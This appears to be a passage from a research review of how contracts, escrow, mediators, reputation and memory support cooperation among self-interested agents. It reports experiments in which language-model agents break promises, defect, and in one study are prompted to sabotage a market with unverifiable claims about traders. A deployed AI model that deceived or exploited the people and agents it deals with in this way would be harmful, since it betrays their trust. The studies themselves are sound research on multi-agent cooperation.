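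The reward has to depend on the right behaviour, though. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players leave the game after signing, in which case both players get a fixed amount between 0 and 1. This option made players slightly more willing to sign, but as soon as signing cost anything, almost none of them cooperated and they tended to leave instead.

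Song and Han then added rewards under two rules. The strict rule rewards only signers who cooperate, while the flexible rule also rewards signers who leave. Suppose leaving and the reward are each worth 0.5. Under the flexible rule, a signer who leaves gets 1 whatever its partner does, before subtracting the cost of signing. A signer who cooperates gets 1.5 if its partner also cooperates, but −0.5 if its partner defects. As the payoff from leaving rose, more agents signed, left and collected the reward. The strict rule therefore produced more cooperation, although the flexible rule could produce more total welfare when the payoff from leaving was high and the budget was small.

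Paying agents just for signing has a similar weakness, because fake signers collect the money too. In the model by Ogbo and colleagues, two firms do best by adopting different technologies, and the firm that gets the more profitable one compensates the other. When one technology was much more profitable, coordination fell steadily as the institution moved reward money from compliance to signing, and punishments sometimes did better than rewards, by up to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the budget and how it was divided. When the technologies were closer in profit, rewards kept coordination high until about 90 per cent of the budget went to signing.

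Agents who never sign can also benefit from the restraint of those who do. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four GPT-4 agents playing the apple-gathering game from the previous section, with the same kind of contract. The agents' total reward averaged 10.32 without contracts, 11.84 when only half of them could use contracts, and 13.72 when all of them could.

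Agents with contracts earned 28.6 per cent more than those without, but their lead shrank over time. The agents without contracts picked apples more aggressively, whether they knew about the contracts or only saw others doing better. Yan and colleagues ran each version five times, with a model that is now far out of date, so this is an early illustration of the problem and doesn't measure its size. A contract could require everyone to sign before it takes effect, but then any agent could block it.

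### Paying or working first

In many deals, one party has to act before the other. Suppose a customer will pay 10 for a job that costs the supplier 6. If the customer pays first, the supplier can keep the money and do nothing. If the supplier works first, the customer can refuse to pay.

The customer and supplier can reduce the risk by splitting the job into five stages. The customer pays 2 at the start of each stage, and the supplier then does work that costs it 1.2. The customer has at most 2 at risk at any time, instead of 10.

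Splitting the deal into stages limits the loss, but the supplier can still gain 1.2 by taking the money and leaving in the last stage. The deal therefore unravels like a repeated game with a known last round. A deposit of more than 1.2 prevents this, because the supplier would lose it by leaving at any stage. Without stages, the deposit would have to exceed 6.

When the customer pays in five stages, the parties have to check the work five times instead of once, and each stage has to be useful on its own. If a bridge is worth 12 to the customer when finished and nothing before, the supplier can stop before the last span and demand almost 12 to build it, although the customer has already paid 8.

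Another solution is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until the seller has delivered. *Escrows are optics* (2021) describes the basic version. The buyer deposits the price, and the seller can check that the money is there and can't go to anyone else. The seller then ships the goods and the buyer releases the money, so a seller who doesn't deliver gets nothing.

A buyer who already has the goods gains nothing by releasing the payment, and could demand a discount for doing so. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) proposes a scheme in which both sides also put down deposits, so stalling costs the buyer money too. The scheme suits digital goods that the buyer can check. If the buyer can't verify delivery, doing without a trusted third party becomes much harder and may be impossible.

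The deadlines also have to be coordinated. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for purchases by AI agents, the escrow and the system that reserves the goods run on separate clocks. If the escrow expired during delivery, the seller might deliver without being paid. The protocol therefore stops issuing delivery orders a few minutes before the escrow expires, and the escrow has to expire before the reservation does. A seller can't use escrow for goods it can't reserve for at least those few minutes.

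Escrow also fails if one party can overpower whoever holds the money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could put resources in escrow to show that it won't use powerful AI to attack others. The United States might seize the resources by force, or wait to attack until it got them back. The holder could threaten to destroy the resources at the first sign of an attack, which would force the attacker to strike two targets at once. It is also unclear how large the stake would have to be.

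Someone selling an idea faces the same problem, because a buyer who has seen the idea can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) shows that a seller who foresees this reveals nothing and gets only the part of the idea's value they can realise alone. It proposes letting AI agents for both sides examine the idea inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps it secret. This protection depends on the hardware, whose weaknesses an earlier section described.

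### Terms that the parties can reopen

A contract may fail to protect whoever invests first if the other side can renegotiate it afterwards. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Without a contract, the buyer could offer almost nothing once the seller had spent the money, because nobody else wanted the product.

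An option gives the buyer the right to buy at 15. The buyer would gain 7 by using it on an adapted product but lose 5 on an unadapted one, so the seller adapts the product and earns 15 − 8 = 7. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and offer a new price, it will again offer almost nothing.

Yao and colleagues compared the models with people in an experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz reported in 2011.

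| Contract | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Games between models in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.5% | 0 of 288 |
| **Automatic sale at 15** | 23.4% | 0 of 288 |
| **Option, renegotiation allowed** | 67.2% | 0 of 288 |
| **Option, no renegotiation** | 90.9% | 288 of 288 |

Many people invested under an option that in theory gave them no protection, perhaps because both sides treated 15 as the fair price. The models did exactly what the theory predicts, even in a second experiment that no longer told them to maximise profit. In a separate test, buyers who learned that the seller had already adapted the product offered at most 1.

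The models might have reproduced a memorized textbook answer, that options protect investment. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even if the seller didn't adapt the product. None of the 48 sellers who faced this choice did. The main experiment covers only two models in single encounters with fully stated payoffs, so it can't show what they would do if they had a reputation to protect.

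If the seller doesn't adapt the product, a ban on renegotiation prevents its sale, even though it is still worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. Both parties would then want to drop the ban, and if they can, it no longer protects the investment. The option price also has to be above 10 and below 22, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly what the product is worth to the buyer.

### Gaps and disputed meaning

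The river-cleaning contract in the previous section was incomplete, meaning that it didn't specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. They compare these contracts with the reward functions used to train AI systems, which also fail to capture everything their designers care about.

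Suppose two companies in different countries agree that each may use a shared computer cluster "at night", but don't mention a time zone. Each can then claim the hours that suit it. Writing the exact hours into a program would prevent the dispute, but the program couldn't make an exception in an emergency. The companies could instead let a judge decide what they meant, but each would gain by persuading the judge, and both would have to trust the judge's competence and honesty.

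*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a test called CT-Bench. Two players cross a 4 × 4 board of coloured squares from one corner to the opposite one, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player has only red and green chips, and the other has only blue and green. A player scores 20 points for finishing plus 5 for each chip left, or nothing if it doesn't finish.

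Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, each played against a copy of itself. Each was prompted to care only about its own score. Each player could finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, both needed the other's chips on another 20, and only one needed help on the remaining 40.

In the main version, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but could break these promises. They broke about 32 per cent on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Haiku to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

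- In a coded contract, a judge model turned the negotiated terms into a list of squares, and both players had to approve it. A program then transferred the chips automatically. A player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero.
- In a natural-language contract, the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it.
- In a point-sharing contract, each player promised the other up to 20 points for reaching its own goal.

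| | No contract | Coded | Natural language | Point-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint reward as a share of the maximum** | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| **Games in which both players finished** | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| **Games with an agreed contract** | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |

On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded one and only 46 per cent with a natural-language one. The judge was not the main reason for the low natural-language figure. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so the players had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 3.0 per game with coded contracts and 1.4 with natural-language ones. When models with natural-language contracts declined a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per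 cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for coded contracts. They seem to have treated an incomplete contract as complete. A list of covered squares may make the gaps easier to see.

The judge made three errors in 1,155 approved moves, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. This count excludes any moves it wrongly refused. Wyse and colleagues also did not test players who set out to mislead the judge, so its error rate is a poor guide to how reliable it would be when large sums give parties a reason to do so.

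Coded contracts also help less when players don't have to trust each other as much. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot instead of promising to hand them over later, coded contracts raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Who gained from the models' contracts

On the boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Both players did better than they could have alone in only 6 per cent of these games. The coded contracts often had each player cover the same number of squares, although the stronger player could have asked for more.

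Point-sharing contracts were much less equal. On 39 per cent of these boards, and 74 per cent for the Qwen models, only one player stood to receive any points from the other. Stronger players who presented a final offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Even when neither player was stronger, the one who opened the negotiation got about 60 per cent of the points.

A contract with one-sided terms can still benefit both sides. In one game, two GPT-4.1 agents agreed that the weaker player would hand over 18 points for finishing and receive none. The weaker player said it needed a single chip, worth 5 points to the stronger player. If both then took a shortest route of six moves, the weaker player would score 57 instead of nothing, and the stronger player 83 instead of 70. The weaker player would keep most of the gain because the rules capped transfers at 20 points. But a cap can also prevent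 useful deals. If the weaker player had needed five chips, worth 25 points, the maximum transfer would not have covered them.

Keeping one's position private can also protect against exploitation. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's chips and best routes, the stronger player's contracts put it 12.9 points ahead on average, compared with 5.1 when they could not. But hidden information can prevent agreement, as in the earlier example of two countries on the verge of war.

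Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises. It scored 51.5 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With a coded contract, they scored 65.2 and 48.5, so even the model that had been breaking its promises did better. GPT-4.1 and Haiku, which kept most of their promises to each other, had less to gain, and their combined score fell from about 132 to 120 with coded contracts.

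## Which arrangements work among language-model agents

Most of the language-model experiments described so far tested one arrangement at a time, using different models and games, so they can't show which arrangement works best. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first to compare several arrangements on the same models and games.

### How the comparison worked

The researchers used six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of them played each of four social dilemmas three times. Two of the dilemmas were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public-goods game, with the payoffs used earlier.

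In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. Both would like 5 points, but each gains by undercutting the other, which drives the numbers down to 2. In the fourth, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

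The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, to discourage textbook answers. The models played the plain games and then the same games under four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with probability δ = 0.8 after each round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round, with the same δ. In one version they saw their partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version they also saw the records of the people their partner had played.
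- **Mediators.** Each model designed a mediator, all players voted on the designs, and each then chose whether to delegate its move to the winner.
- **Contracts.** Each model proposed a payment for each action. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough δ. The proof uses strategies like grim trigger.

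The proof for reputation requires the fuller histories. A player keeps its good standing by cooperating with players in good standing, and loses it by defecting against any of them. To judge a past defection, an observer must therefore know whether the victim was in good standing, which depends on the victim's own record. With short histories, or any history cut off after a few rounds as in the experiment, the researchers prove only the weaker result that a Nash equilibrium supports cooperation.

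Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. The theorem therefore cannot predict which arrangement will work best.

### What each arrangement achieved

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the models' average points, converted to this scale.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
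|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Reputation, fuller histories** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Reputation, short histories** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediators** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. Under the four arrangements, the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and equilibrium, so they seem to have cooperated because doing so raised their own payoffs.

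Almost all of the lead that contracts have over mediators comes from the public-goods game. Averaged over the other three games, contracts score 0.78 and mediators 0.77. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, and such failures matter more in a larger group. If each player independently delegates 80 per cent of the time, two players both delegate 64 per cent of the time, but three all delegate only 51 per cent of the time.

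### Selection among the models

These averages assume that all six configurations are equally common. In practice, people might abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard set of equations for how successful strategies spread. At each of 1,000 steps, they calculated each model's average earnings against the current population, then increased the shares of the models that earned more. At the growth rate they chose, if one model earns one point more than another at every step, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10 per cent per step, or about 150-fold over 50 steps.

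Selection raised the average payoff to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediators and contracts. Without a mechanism, it lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02. The researchers could not simulate selection under reputation because partners changed every round and no pairing had its own score.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma without a mechanism, a defector earns one point more than a cooperator against any partner. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points in this setting, while the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. As GPT-4o's share of the population shrank, the other models lost the partner they had been exploiting, and their averages fell to 1. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is weakly dominant, so delegation spreads instead of defection.

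Repetition is less secure because its outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies. Suppose some agents play tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and δ is 0.8. With each round weighted by its chance of taking place, tit-for-tat averages 2 per round against itself and 0.8 against a defector, while a defector averages 1.4 against tit-for-tat and 1 against another defector. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more than defection only if it makes up over a quarter of the population, and below that share selection favours defection.

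Results with other models also vary. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four newer models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggressive strategies won in up to 77 per cent of runs that started from a biased population. With GPT-5.4 Mini and one particular prompt, cooperative strategies won in 70 per cent. The near-perfect scores in CoopEval may therefore depend on the six configurations it tested.

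Selection also only chooses among existing models. It cannot show what would happen if someone built a model to exploit the survivors.

### The models' own proposals

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators the models designed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 points lower in the other two games. Cooperation was weakly dominant under 94 per cent of the contracts proposed for the public-goods game and 81 per cent of those for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, 83 per cent of Claude's proposals succeeded, compared with 50 to 67 per cent of the other models'.

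The size of the payment needed may explain part of this pattern. A player loses half a point by contributing to the public good, so the smallest bonus the rules allowed, one point, is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one point only makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the trust game, the second player can gain 10 points by keeping the proceeds, so the contract has to shift the payoffs by more than 10 points in favor of sharing.

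The players needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and when one did, all the players signed the winning contract at an even higher rate.

Claude still did badly under contracts in the mixed population. In the public-goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", and say that the problem usually fades as GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defect, become rarer. A contract set the same payment for an action no matter which player took it, so the payments cancelled out when everyone acted alike. A player could lose by signing only if it acted differently from the others, for example by cooperating under a badly designed contract that rewarded defection. Claude's results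 varied widely between the three repeats, so a few large payments may have caused most of its loss.

That rule about payments also excluded the unequal terms discussed in earlier sections. A proposer could not charge its partner a fee for signing, and a mediator had to choose the same action for everyone who delegated to it. The high scores show that models can agree on a fair contract when the format allows only fair ones, but they might have disagreed more if each could have asked for a larger share.

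### Why reputation did badly

Reputation failed partly because the records were bad from the start. In the first round of the public-goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions defected or undercut 50 to 100 per cent of the time. If half the agents in a large population defect in the first round of a three-player game, a player's next two partners both have clean records only a quarter of the time. Models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

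The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. In their reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the partner's intentions 58 per cent of the time and did not mention returning good behaviour.

Agents cooperated less when given the fuller histories, even though these should have helped them tell unprovoked defection from justified punishment. The histories came as nested lists of who had played whom, which may have been hard for the models to use. In further Prisoner's Dilemma tests with short histories, cooperation also fell as δ rose, the opposite of what theory predicts. Models averaged 1.54 points when δ was 0.7 and 1.32 when it was 0.9. With only three repeats, some of this may be chance.

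Other ways of sharing information have worked better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied a game in which an agent can give up a small payoff so that a stranger gains a larger one, and no pair meets twice. The agents could gossip publicly about one another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip could sustain cooperation among self-interested models that read one another's messages before deciding. Gossip includes a judgement as well as facts, so its readers may not have to do the judging that the models in CoopEval did poorly. However, dishonest agents can use gossip to mislead others.

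### Longer memory

In the theory of repeated games, players need to remember past rounds to punish defection, but *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often cooperate less when they can see more of the past. Seven open models played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds in versions of the same four games. The researchers told the models that the game would continue with probability 0.99 and that they should aim for long-term reward. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

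Most models rarely cooperated in the public-goods and trust games when they could see no past rounds. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see one to five. Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by widely varying amounts, and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten.

| | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
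|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| **Gemma-3-12B, trust game** | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| **Mistral-7B, trust game** | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods** | 100% (rounded) | 100% |

A long history probably reduces cooperation by keeping past retaliation in view for many rounds, which prolongs the cycle that makes tit-for-tat fragile. An agent that sees only two rounds soon forgets a defection, which works as a crude form of forgiveness. When Liu and colleagues paired agents with short and long memories in the trust game, the agent with the long memory generally cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

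To separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, which rules out prompt length as the main cause of the drop. A sensible agent would also cooperate more after learning that its partner had nearly always cooperated, so the models were not necessarily reasoning badly.

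Written reasoning usually made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in one game when it answered directly, and 6.9 per cent when it reasoned first. The kind of reasoning mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public-goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate then rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game, and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Such an agent is easy to exploit, and playing against copies of itself would not reveal this.

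*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation among these agents, whereas a little memory usually helped in the study by Liu and colleagues. The best memory length therefore depends on the setting. In CoopEval, changing the memory length between two and four rounds made little difference to the effect of repetition.

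### A marketplace with defectors

The games in CoopEval are small, and its contracts and mediators cost nothing and never fail. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a more complicated setting, a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds and added programs that always defected, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants.

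| Arrangement | Total benefit per honest agent |
|---|---|
| **Mediator** | 1,556 |
| **Choosing trading partners** | 1,352 |
| **Regulator that fines and suspends** | 1,288 |
| **Messages only** | 1,209 |
| **Contracts with a penalty for breach** | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 1,105 |
| **Complaints to a court, for a fee** | 852 |
| **Paying to punish others** | 685 |

Mediators did well again and reputation did badly, but contracts did worse than the market with only messages. Ng and Shen blame the effort of proposing, reviewing and signing a contract for each trade. Agents let 725 contracts expire, rejected another 723, and broke 21.3 per cent of those that came due. In CoopEval, by contrast, one signature covered the whole game and payment was automatic. How a contract works in practice matters as much as whether one is available, as was also the case with the coded and natural-language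 contracts that Wyse and colleagues compared.

The two studies also have different baselines. CoopEval's baseline games last one round. The traders met repeatedly, remembered who had cheated them and could warn others, so they had much of the benefit of repetition and reputation even without a formal mechanism. Honest agents who were already trading successfully had little to gain from a contract.

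Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in the table may be chance. They then attacked the mediated market with language models prompted to sabotage it. The most damaging attack lowered the honest agents' benefit by 13.3 per cent. It cited real trades and added claims about traders' motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. But the first and crudest attack raised the benefit by 14 per cent, which suggests that chance alone could produce a change of that size.

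### Threats and changes of framing

Neither study tested deliberate extortion. The saboteurs tried to do damage but demanded nothing in return for stopping, and no model in CoopEval could bind itself to reject every contract that gave it less than it wanted. A direct test would let one agent make such a commitment before the others vote, then measure how often the others give in and how much cooperation is lost when they refuse.

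The results may also not carry over to newer models or to agents with other instructions. The prompts in *CoopEval* told the models to care only about their own points. Perrault and Wilder (2026) found in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that changing how a task is framed, or the role suggested to a model, can change its behaviour dramatically. They also note that different motives can produce the same cooperation. An agent that helps a copy of itself because it values the copy's success should keep helping when their interests diverge, while one that helps because they share a goal should stop. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish these motives in an experiment where the agents' interests never diverge.
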